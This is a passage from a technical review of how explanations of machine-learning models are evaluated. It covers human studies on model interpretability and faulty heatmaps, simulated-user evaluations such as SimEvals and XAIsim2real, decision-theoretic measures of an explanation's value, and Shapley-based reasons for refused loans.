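*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models' predictions were the same to the nearest $100,000 for almost every apartment.

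Participants first saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and the true prices. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, even compared with those who saw none. The paper doesn't establish why, but one of the eight was a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which may have looked like an error.

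Understanding the model better didn't make people follow it more. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying it. But the group with two visible coefficients strayed from its predictions as much as the group with eight hidden ones. The group with two visible coefficients reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

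The coefficients made people worse at catching the model's mistakes. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, much smaller than the benefit for guessing the model's predictions.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

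weight of advice = | final estimate − first estimate | / | model's prediction − first estimate |

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again didn't differ significantly between the group with two visible coefficients and the group with eight hidden ones, but this time people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the mistakes.

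The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants about the apartment's unusual layout. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients did worse again than people who didn't, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they were warned.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe this as information overload, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two coefficients are not much information to take in. Seeing how the model calculated its price may instead have made the price more convincing. The warning would help in either case, because it identified the problem directly.

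No single complexity score could predict all three outcomes. The count correctly predicts that people will find it easier to guess the model's output from two visible coefficients than from eight. But an explanation with no coefficients has a count of 0, and people who saw none were better at catching mistakes and worse at guessing the output than those who saw two. Entropy might not distinguish the two models, because the six extra features together changed most predictions by less than $100,000 and so would add little to the entropy unless large contributions cancelled out.

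### Explanations with known errors

Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness by making heatmaps wrong by a chosen amount. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines on a chart. Each line contained one planted peak or valley covering 15% of its length, and a simulated AI labelled the line A for a peak and B for a valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the planted one. They also had to work out which shape went with which label, because the heatmap marked only the location.

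The researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the planted feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, and each participant saw only one level of coverage.

| Overlap with the planted feature | Correct predictions of the AI's label | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
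| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. From 70% to 55%, the researchers ruled out a fall of 10 percentage points or more. They interpreted this pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference to accuracy.

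The results would also fit a steady decline that levels off near chance at 70%, which weakens the case for a threshold. The two earlier drops were similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. Guessing gives 50%, so people who scored 54.4% could drop only about 4 more points.

Individual scores varied widely. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, and many of the others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. When asked what the AI was looking for, some participants described only the highlighting, and they may never have realised that they should look at the line underneath.

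Errors may matter less in other tasks. A heatmap of a husky could be off by the same proportion and still show that the classifier was responding to snow. It is also unclear where LIME or SHAP would fall on this scale, because most faithfulness metrics use removal tests rather than measuring overlap with a planted feature.

Many participants didn't seem to notice the errors. At full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, even though feedback during practice had shown them that they were doing little better than chance. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and in most cases hardly at all when they weren't. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been a poor way to discover that the heatmaps were wrong.

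The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it shows that people lost the benefit of a good explanation but not that a bad one harmed them. Baer and colleagues review three earlier experiments that did find harm from plainly wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that such explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with AI support. Cabitza and colleagues reported similar results with logic puzzles. Spitzer and colleagues tested people on architectural styles and found that they also did worse on their own afterwards.

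Changes in reliance could explain lower accuracy while people were working with the AI. But the later harm in the architecture experiment occurred when the AI was no longer available, so those participants had probably learned something false.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because people shown maps unrelated to the classifier became worse at predicting it. The evidence appears to come from three experiments by Colin and colleagues. Those maps made people's predictions slightly worse in two of them and slightly better in the third, so the conclusion is too strong.

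People who do notice a flaw may explain it away. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), earlier research found that when an AI's decision is right but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two before they doubt the decision. They are more likely to question the decision if a visual explanation conflicts with a written one.

### What people say they want

Asking people which properties they need would be much easier. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 lay people with financial investments to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 properties are for different uses. The lay participants imagined an AI that gives investment advice. The table shows some of their average ratings.

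| Property | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Learning about the field | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.12 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 4.78 |
| Stability (similar cases get similar explanations) | 4.12 | 3.94 | 4.38 | 4.12 |
| Completeness (covers everything the AI uses) | 3.69 | 3.59 | 4.09 | 4.19 |
| Easy to understand | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 3.72 |
| Compactness (only necessary information) | 3.12 | 2.84 | 3.59 | 2.62 |

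Both groups gave faithfulness the highest overall rating. Compactness came last among lay people and ninth among experts. Both groups also gave high ratings to explanations that communicate the AI's uncertainty and the explanation's limits. None of the faithfulness or complexity formulas measures either of these properties.

These ratings are useful for deciding which properties to test, but they don't measure whether those properties help people. The participants rated descriptions of properties without using explanations for any of these jobs. They could also rate everything highly, since they never had to give up one property to get another. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights to combine an explanation's scores into one total for each use. But ratings of 4.78 for faithfulness and 2.62 for compactness don't measure how much faithfulness an auditor would give up for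 a shorter explanation.

The experiments also suggest that people are poor judges of what will help them. Lay people cared least about compactness, but seeing the eight coefficients made apartment buyers' estimates of the model worse than seeing none. Although lay people cared most about faithfulness, over a third of the people shown badly misplaced heatmaps believed they understood the AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, also found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects when researchers tested their understanding.

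Preferences can still matter, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike. They also reflect effort to some extent, since the participants who read rules about aliens disliked the same features that slowed them down. Liao and colleagues accept that opinions may not match behaviour and call for experiments to check those opinions.

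## Simulated users as a bridge between properties and tasks

Experiments on people can cover only a few combinations of explanation and task. Comparing four kinds of explanation on three tasks takes twelve groups of participants, and also varying the model or the time limit soon requires hundreds of people. Before recruiting participants, researchers can train a computer model to do the same task. This simulated user gets whatever a participant would see, such as an applicant's details and the attributions, and learns from examples with the right answers. Its accuracy on new examples then measures how much the explanation reveals about the answer.

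To test forward simulation with the loan model, a researcher could record the features, the attributions against the average and the lender's decision for a few hundred applicants, then train a simulated user to predict the decision. The simulated user would soon be right nearly every time, because it could learn the shortcut of adding up the attributions. The same attributions would not help it tell lender A from lender B, since they are identical for both. A simulated user gives the explanation a separate score for each task, which provides the link to tasks that Nofshin and colleagues found missing from most definitions.

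Simulated users can also help show whether an unhelpful explanation lacks information or people can't read it, which the heatmap studies left open. The information was there if a simulated user succeeds where people fail. If the simulated user also fails, the information is probably missing, although another kind of model or more training might have found it.

### Agents and people on three tasks

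Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) named this procedure SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who wrote about baselines. They call the simulated users agents, built them as small neural networks, and compared the agents with people on three tasks.

For forward simulation, they used the human results from a study by Hase and Bansal, in which people predicted a model's output from tabular data. Participants saw an explanation from LIME, a rule from Anchors, or no explanation. An Anchors rule lists conditions that are sufficient to fix the prediction.

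For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues ran new studies with 80 people each, 20 for each kind of explanation. In one, participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and said whether a model would raise the price if the item were longer. In the other, they judged whether a model that predicts income had been trained on faulty data, in which some high earners' ages had been overwritten with the average age of 38. In both studies, people answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

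The explanations in the new studies included SHAP, LIME and the attributions from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its attributions can be read directly from the model. In the table, the agents for the first two tasks learned from 16 examples, about as many as each person saw in the new studies. The agents for the faulty data could learn from up to 1,000 examples.

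| Task | Shown with the input | Agents' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of more length | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
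| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In the new studies, whenever an explanation gave the agents a large advantage, it also gave people a statistically significant one. The best method depended on the task. Only LIME helped with the furniture question, but people who had it couldn't detect the faulty data, while those with SHAP or the GAM often could.

The furniture result follows from what the two methods calculate. In half of the questions, the price rose with length up to a peak and then fell. Suppose the peak is at a length of 12.5. Making an item longer raises its price if its length is 11.5 but lowers it if its length is 13.5. The price formula subtracts the squared distance from the peak, so each of these items loses 1 for its length. If lengths are spread evenly up to 5 either side of the peak, the average loss is 8.3. SHAP therefore gives length an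 attribution of about +7.3 for both items, although the right answers are opposite. LIME fits its linear model only to the outputs near each item, so its coefficient for length is positive for the shorter item and negative for the longer one.

Chen and colleagues used a new price formula for every question. With a single formula, an agent could have memorised where the peak was and answered without the explanation.

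People did much worse than the agents even with the right explanation. Their scores with LIME on the furniture task had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, because many worked out how to use the numbers but others never did. The pilot studies had gone even worse. People struggled with three or more features, so the final version used two. When given a fuller description of the scores, several also thought a positive number for length meant a longer item would cost more, so the researchers cut the description. A simulation can't predict this kind of mistake because an agent never reads the instructions. Chen and colleagues advise acting only on large differences between agents, and discounting an agent's success with a complicated explanation.

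Some of the agents' results also depend on easily overlooked details. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME's explanation included the prediction of LIME's own linear model, which nearly reveals the answer. When the agents saw only LIME's weights, their accuracy after 16 examples dropped from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% for Anchors, though the margins of error overlap. LIME's lead on that task may therefore come from the included prediction rather than the attributions.

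The results also depend on the type of agent. On the furniture task, when the researchers replaced the neural network with a collection of decision trees, the agent's accuracy after 16 examples was 48% with every explanation. After 64 examples it was 99.6% with LIME and still about 48% with the others. A researcher who had picked this agent and matched its training to the participants' 15 practice questions would have dropped LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

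For the faulty data, the ranking changed with the size of the fault. When only 5% of the high earners had the wrong age, the agents' accuracy fell to 58.7% with the GAM, slightly below the 60.9% with LIME, but was still 81.3% with SHAP.

Explanations tested with a simulated user still need a separate check for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a highlighter that marks punctuation whenever the answer is wrong. An agent would quickly learn to exploit this pattern and would score very well. Chen and colleagues tell researchers to also check that an explanation is faithful and stable, because an agent could reach high accuracy with an explanation that misleads people.

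### Simulated fraud analysts

The furniture task was artificial and most of the participants were crowdworkers. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a real job, in which professional analysts review possibly fraudulent online purchases with the help of a model that estimates the probability of fraud. In an experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts saw each transaction's 112 features and the model's score. In three of the conditions they also saw the six largest attributions from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another method for trees.

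The experiment measured how much money the analysts' mistakes cost:

percent dollar regret = 1 − realised revenue / possible revenue

For each condition, Martin and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 transactions and tested it on 500 others that the analysts had reviewed. A regret of 0 means that every decision was right, and lower is better. The fraud model column gives the result of relying on that model's score alone.

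| Shown with the transaction | Fraud model alone | Simulated analysts | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

Neither the simulated analysts nor the real ones performed significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues present this agreement as early evidence that running the simulation first could have avoided the need to test unhelpful explanations on real analysts.

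It is weak evidence because the margins of error are wide. The 90% interval for simulated analysts given only the score runs from 4.7% to 12.7%, which includes the results for all three explanations. A simulation with no connection to human behaviour would often have found no difference either. The comparison also included no helpful explanation, so it could not show that the method can pick one out for this job.

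LIME had the highest regret in both columns, but this more specific match may only reflect harder transactions. Each condition used different transactions, and the fraud model alone also did worst on LIME's. Compared with the fraud model alone, the simulated analysts cut regret by 37% in the LIME condition, more than in any other.

The simulated analysts also didn't imitate individual decisions especially well. Martin and colleagues measured how well the simulation's output separated the transactions that the real analysts called fraudulent from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simulation scored between 0.68 and 0.73. Using the fraud model's score alone gave about the same result, 0.70 to 0.73.

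Simulations may be more useful for suggesting new study designs. Martin and colleagues retrained the simulated analysts without the 112 features, leaving only the model's score and the six attributions. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%, but rose to 9.7% with TreeSHAP and 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading only the score and TreeInterpreter's explanation, but nobody has tested whether they would decide as well. Three analysts rated each feature's importance for spotting fraud from 0 to 4, and the features in all three methods' explanations averaged only slightly above 2.

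### Explanations built to have one property

Like most user studies of attributions, SimEvals compare named methods, so the results don't identify which property helped. Nofshin and colleagues developed XAIsim2real, which instead uses explanations built to have a chosen property. Simulated users try these explanations on several tasks, and people then test the most promising results.

Each explanation had to be as faithful as possible within its constraint, because a property such as robustness is worthless without some faithfulness. There were four kinds:

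- Faithful explanations describe the model near the input, with no other constraint.
- Sparse explanations keep only two attributions.
- Robust explanations give the same attributions for every input, so the ratio L from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is 0.
- Sparse and robust explanations give the same two attributions for every input.

The researchers wrote three models to make these properties conflict. In the sparse model, one feature determines which of two others decides the output. The wiggle model has ten features and switches between four sets of weights, many of them as small as 0.1. The trend-plus-wiggle model combines a steady trend in each feature with a fast wave.

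The tasks were forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and detecting a forbidden feature. The simulated user was a decision tree that used at most two yes-or-no questions about its input numbers to reach an answer. It was trained on ten examples, with the numbers rounded to one significant figure to keep the arithmetic at a human level. For forward simulation, its input also included the sum of each attribution multiplied by its feature's value. A second version, meant to represent someone short of time, included only the two largest attributions in this sum.

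Nofshin and colleagues compared explanations across 18 combinations of three tasks, three models and two simulated users. Ten combinations showed a clear difference between explanations, and the researchers chose four of those to test on people.

| Task | Model | Simulated user | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a forbidden feature | Wiggle | Unrestricted | Faithful |
| Counterfactual simulation | Trend plus wiggle | Unrestricted | Robust |
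| Forward simulation | Sparse | Unrestricted | Faithful or sparse |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | Sparse | Two attributions only | Sparse |

Faithful explanations work best on the forbidden-feature task because the wiggle model often gives the forbidden feature a small weight. A sparse explanation shows that weight as zero, so an auditor would clear a model that uses the feature. A robust explanation shows the same number for every case, so an auditor can't tell which decisions involved the feature. In an earlier version of the simulation, the simulated user was right 94% of the time with faithful explanations and between 53% and 56% of the time with the others.

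In that earlier version, the simulated user's accuracy on forward simulation was 92% with faithful explanations and 88% with sparse ones. When the user was limited to two attributions, accuracy fell to 69% with faithful explanations and stayed at 88% with sparse ones. This prediction follows partly from the setup, since a user limited to two attributions loses nothing when the explanation contains only two.

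### Why a robust explanation can beat a faithful one

Trend plus wiggle adds up one term for each feature x, with a different trend weight w for each:

term = w × x + 5 × sin(20x)

The weights are 20, −1, −20 and 1. For the feature with a weight of 20, the trend rises by 20 per unit, but the wave is falling steeply at an input of x = 0.15, so the slope there is 20 + 100 × cos(3), or about −79. An explanation that is faithful to the model very close to this input gives the feature about −79. The robust explanation gives it the trend weight of 20, whatever the input is.

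| Increase in x | Actual change in the output | Change implied by −79 | Change implied by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 | −3.5 | −7.9 | +2 |
| 1 | +15.1 | −79 | +20 |

Only the faithful explanation gives the right direction for the two smaller changes. For an increase of 1, the robust explanation is right and the faithful one is badly wrong. The wave stays between −5 and +5, so it can change the output by at most 10. Any change in x of more than 0.5 moves the trend by more than 10, so the output must move in the same direction as the trend.

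One question in the human experiment involved lowering a measurement by 15. That change moves the trend by 300 for this feature and by 15 even for features with a weight of 1 or −1, so the sign of the trend weight always gives the right answer for a change of that size.

The trend weights help because they describe the model well over long distances. Robustness alone wouldn't be enough, since an explanation with constant but wrong weights would be just as robust. Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness within 0.05 of the input, where the local explanation had an error of 3.3 and the trend weights had an error of 23.7. If they had measured it over changes as large as 15, the trend weights would have been more faithful. They acknowledge that the robust explanation captures the model's behaviour more globally.

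An explanation should be accurate for changes of the size the user is asking about, which is Han and colleagues' point about neighbourhoods applied to a task. An applicant asking about a pay rise of 100 euros needs an explanation that is accurate close to their current situation, while an applicant considering a career change needs an explanation that is accurate much further from it. "Use robust explanations for counterfactual questions" is therefore too general a conclusion to draw from this model.

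### The predictions tested on people

To test the predictions, Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Participants acted as medical staff for aliens and received the attributions as advice from an "alien researcher", with no mention of AI. Depending on the task, they said whether an alien was healthy, whether its risk score had gone up or down, or whether a doctor had used the alien's glow, a forbidden measurement. Each person saw one kind of explanation, studied ten solved cases, wrote down a strategy and then answered 30 questions. The time-pressure condition added a countdown. Groups ranged from 7 to 13 people, with a median of 10.

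The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held among all participants, and 13 held when Nofshin and colleagues looked only at the top-scoring half of each group. Two of the counts below are worked out from these totals. They are ranges because the published results list one difference in ordinary forward simulation as both holding and not significant.

| Task | Differences predicted | Significant among all participants | Significant among the top half |
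|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a forbidden feature | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 5 | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| Forward simulation | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | 5 | 0 | 2 or 3 |

None of the significant differences contradicted the simulation. The forbidden-feature result is the most secure, since all three differences held for all participants. It is also the least surprising, because someone with a faithful explanation only has to check whether one number is zero. People did better than the simulated user on this task. They tended to treat any nonzero value as a violation, while the decision tree used a higher cut-off and missed some small attributions. One participant with sparse explanations noticed that the advice showed zero for glow even in solved cases where the doctor had used it, and doubted whether to rely on the advice.

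The paper's account of time pressure doesn't match its table of results. The text says that people did significantly worse with faithful explanations than with sparse ones (p < 0.01), but the table shows no significant difference for any of the five predictions across all participants. The text probably describes the top half of participants, because the total of 13 is possible only if some of the five predictions held in that group.

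Nofshin and colleagues use the result to explain why earlier studies of forward simulation disagree about short explanations. They suggest that brevity matters more when people have less time. This is plausible, but their data from all participants together don't confirm it.

Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of brevity. The sparse model uses so few features that a faithful explanation of it is already short. To make the faithful explanation longer, the researchers added or subtracted 0.6 where an attribution should have been zero. The padded version scored slightly worse on their measure of faithfulness, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.04. So the experiment tested whether invented attributions hinder people. A short explanation of a real model usually leaves out small effects that exist, and omitting those may have different consequences from adding false ones.

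The results for the top half need caution because the researchers chose that half by the outcome they were measuring. It was still worth examining because, in one condition, some people got nearly all 30 questions right and others got about 15, the score expected from guessing. An average over the whole group hides the scores of those who had understood the explanation. But a lender can't know in advance which applicants will understand it. Discarding the bottom half also leaves about five people in a typical group and makes their scores look more alike than the full group's. The chance differences between groups remain, so the p-values come out too small.

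The 17 comparisons also aren't independent. They come from 16 groups, and one group that happened to contain several weak participants would affect up to three comparisons.

Nofshin and colleagues also used the simulation to choose the 30 test questions in each condition. On ten of them, the simulated user had done equally well with any explanation. It had answered another ten correctly with the explanation it did best with, and the last ten incorrectly with that same explanation. The second ten favour the prediction and the last ten work against it, so the selection isn't simply biased. But we can't tell from people's accuracy on this mixture how large the benefit would be on ordinary cases.

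The test also had little chance of finding misses, where people get a benefit that the simulation doesn't predict. People were tested only on conditions with large simulated differences, not on the eight combinations where the simulation had found no clear difference. The test could still have exposed false alarms, where the simulation predicts a benefit that people don't get, but misses matter more to a researcher who uses simulations to discard explanations.

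Participants' written strategies suggest that some of them reached the predicted result in another way. In the counterfactual task, participants with robust explanations often ignored the numbers and worked out rules from the solved cases, such as that a rising pulse lowers the risk score. Participants with faithful or sparse explanations did this less often. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that numbers that never change are easier to ignore, which leaves more attention for the cases. The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the robust explanations helped at all.

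Other participants misused the advice. Four compared glow's attribution with the others instead of checking whether it was zero, and four tried to match the alien's measurements to the attributions. The researchers propose running a small pilot and adjusting the simulated user to fit the results, perhaps with one version for people who work out how to use the explanation and another for those who don't. They are wary of using large language models as simulated users, because such models may remember and apply a complicated explanation better than people can.

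XAIsim2real would be harder to use on a deployed model. The researchers built most of the explanations from their knowledge of the formulas, which they could not do for a bank's neural network. They also treated one model as unknown, generated attributions for it at random, and kept those that scored best on each property. The resulting explanations were too similar in faithfulness and robustness to compare.

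## Choosing a metric from the decision it serves

A simulated user's accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes rarely do equal harm. A lender that approves someone who defaults loses far more than one that refuses someone who would have repaid. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) therefore measures an explanation by how much it improves the expected payoff of a decision.

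A decision problem, in their framework, consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of the two, and the probabilities that link the states to what the user sees. A loan officer can approve or refuse, and the unknown state is whether the applicant would repay. An ideal user knows all the probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. For any information V,

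R(V) = average over V of [ highest expected payoff of any action, given V ]

The value of V is R(V) − R(nothing), where R(nothing) is the best payoff for someone who has to treat every applicant alike.

### A faithful explanation with no value

Suppose the lender gains €1,000 when an approved applicant repays, loses €4,000 when one defaults, and gets nothing from a refusal. Four kinds of applicant are equally common.

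| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Expected payoff of approval |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 95% | +€750 |
| High income, high debt | 85% | +€250 |
| Low income, low debt | 65% | −€750 |
| Low income, high debt | 55% | −€1,250 |

Approving everyone would lose €250 per applicant on average, so an officer with no information should refuse everyone and get €0. An officer who sees income and debt should approve the first two kinds, which earns (750 + 250) / 4 = €250 per applicant.

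Suppose a model outputs exactly these probabilities, and an explanation divides each prediction's difference from the 75% average between income and debt. High income gets +15 points and low income −15, while low debt gets +5 and high debt −5. These attributions are exact because the effects of income and debt add up. But an officer who reads "+15 for income, −5 for debt" already knew that the applicant had a high income and high debt. The best possible payoff is still €250, so the explanation adds nothing.

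Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation computed only from the features and the prediction, if the user already has both. The explanation can present that information differently but can't add to it. For the same reason, an ideal user who sees all the model's inputs gains nothing from its prediction.

They therefore treat the €250 as the maximum value of every explanation, and compare explanations by what each would be worth on its own. The attribution for income is worth the full €250, because high-income applicants repay 90% of the time and low-income applicants 60%. The attribution for debt is worth €0, because low-debt applicants repay 80% of the time, which only breaks even, and the others repay less often.

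The payoffs also determine how short an explanation can be. At these payoffs, leaving debt out of the explanation costs the officer nothing. If a default cost €9,000 instead, only applicants with a 95% chance of repaying would be worth approving. An explanation with both attributions would then be worth €125 per applicant, and one with income alone would be worth €0.

### What the ceiling leaves out about real users

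Real officers don't use all the information they have. Suppose a hurried officer looks only at debt and approves everyone who owes little, which earns €0 on average. The explanation shows that income matters three times as much, so the officer starts approving by income instead and earns €250. This is the largest possible gain, even though the same explanation has no value to an ideal user.

Guo and colleagues define two further quantities. The human-complementary value is the part of the ceiling that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. It is €250 for the hurried officer and would be €0 for one who already approved by income. The behavioural value is the actual change in payoff when people get the explanation. It can be negative, and measuring it requires an experiment. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly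 improve the decisions.

They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, examples of similar reviews by 8, and random highlights by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so that gain may have come from participants reading more carefully or becoming more willing to follow the AI. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't prove that people used the information in the explanation.

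In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Participants' own judgements already captured nearly all the useful information in the explanations, so Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted that the explanations would not help. Running this check before a user study is sensible and requires only a pilot in which people work without explanations. But so far they have made the prediction only after the results were known.

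The ceiling is also hard to calculate for text and images. Every photograph is unique, so an ideal user who had memorised the data would always be right. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs, but the ceiling then depends on how the inputs are grouped. A doctor may also know things about a patient that aren't in the model's inputs, so a ceiling calculated from those features alone may be too low.

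An explanation can help even an ideal user who is unsure how the model works. For example, lenders A and B had identical scores and Shapley attributions, but an applicant who doesn't know which lender they are dealing with can learn from the gradient whether to stay in the job. The proof doesn't cover this case because the features and the score don't determine the gradient. The result therefore applies better to decisions about the world, such as judging whether someone will repay, than to audits of an unfamiliar model.

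Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which a language model, in place of a human auditor, judged whether another model had trained on toxic comments. It used explanations that listed between one and five of that model's internal features. The fourth and fifth features added no information, but the simulated auditor's accuracy gain was 4 percentage points with five features, compared with 2 with three.

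### Matching properties to uses

Often nobody can assign a payoff to each outcome. A less demanding approach, which Liao and colleagues call contextualised evaluation, is to decide which properties matter for each broad kind of use. They distinguish six uses: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with it, adjusting its settings, learning about a subject, and auditing.

Their survey gives some evidence for dividing cases by use rather than by application. Each of the 35 experts considered one of five applications, such as loans, hiring or medical diagnosis, and rated the properties for several uses. The relative ratings changed significantly with the use but not with the application. If that is right, a hospital and a bank that both audit their models could share a standard. But with only about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed real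 differences between applications.

Liao and colleagues propose using these ratings as weights, which can make the best explanation depend on the use. Suppose two explanations are equally faithful, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the longer one scores 0.5 higher on completeness but 0.45 lower on ease of understanding. The table uses the combined ratings of experts and lay people.

| Use | Weight on completeness | Weight on ease of understanding | Longer explanation gains | Longer explanation loses |
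|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 3.34 | 4.07 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Auditing | 4.28 | 3.60 | 2.14 | 1.62 |

The short explanation scores higher for decisions and the long one for auditing, which seems reasonable. But if the gap in ease of understanding were 0.35 instead of 0.45, the longer explanation would lose only 1.42 and would score higher for both uses. The result for decisions therefore depends on how the scores are calibrated, and most of these properties have no agreed scale.

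The ratings also don't determine which formula to use. An auditor who learns that faithfulness comes first still has to choose between infidelity and comprehensiveness, which may rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Liao and colleagues distinguish a property from the method of measuring it and focus on the property. They do suggest how to test one neglected property, the communication of uncertainty. A researcher could ask people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain, instead of asking them to predict the model's output. This test would suit someone who has to decide when not to rely on the AI.

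### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues try to justify the formula itself for one legal use. When a US creditor refuses a loan, the applicant is entitled to the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, the creditor must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and must not leave out a principal one. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and no particular method of choosing the reasons is required. The notices are mainly meant to discourage discrimination, by making creditors state their grounds, and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

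In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. The bank later filed a patent application for the method, which starts with a model that predicts the probability of default. The lender picks a reference profile that it would approve and groups closely related features into factors. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

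The method measures risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. A higher value means a riskier applicant.

Grouping can change which reasons the applicant reads. In one of Nair and colleagues' examples, based on simulated data, the largest contributions for a high-risk applicant came from the number of accounts 30 days past due (1.85), the total amount past due (1.71) and the length of the credit history (1.57). A notice with two reasons would list two measures of late payment and leave out credit history. When they combined the measures of late payment, that group contributed 4.48 and credit history came second with 1.79, so a two-reason notice would include both.

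But a group may be too vague to help. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large contribution from the group doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use.

### An applicant near the approval line

The lender also has to choose the reference. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including very favourable values, percentiles of each feature, and the closest point at which the applicant would pass. They say their method works with any of these, so the lender can't use the arithmetic to choose between them.

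In their illustration, the reference had the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a default probability of 0.016. The lender approved anyone at or below 0.25 and refused an applicant at 0.294. In log-odds, this applicant was 0.22 past the approval line and 3.24 away from the reference. About 93% of the difference that the method divides among the features therefore lies between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. Credit history received 59% of the total and recent credit inquiries 36%, but these shares mostly explain why the applicant isn't excellent, rather than why the lender refused them.

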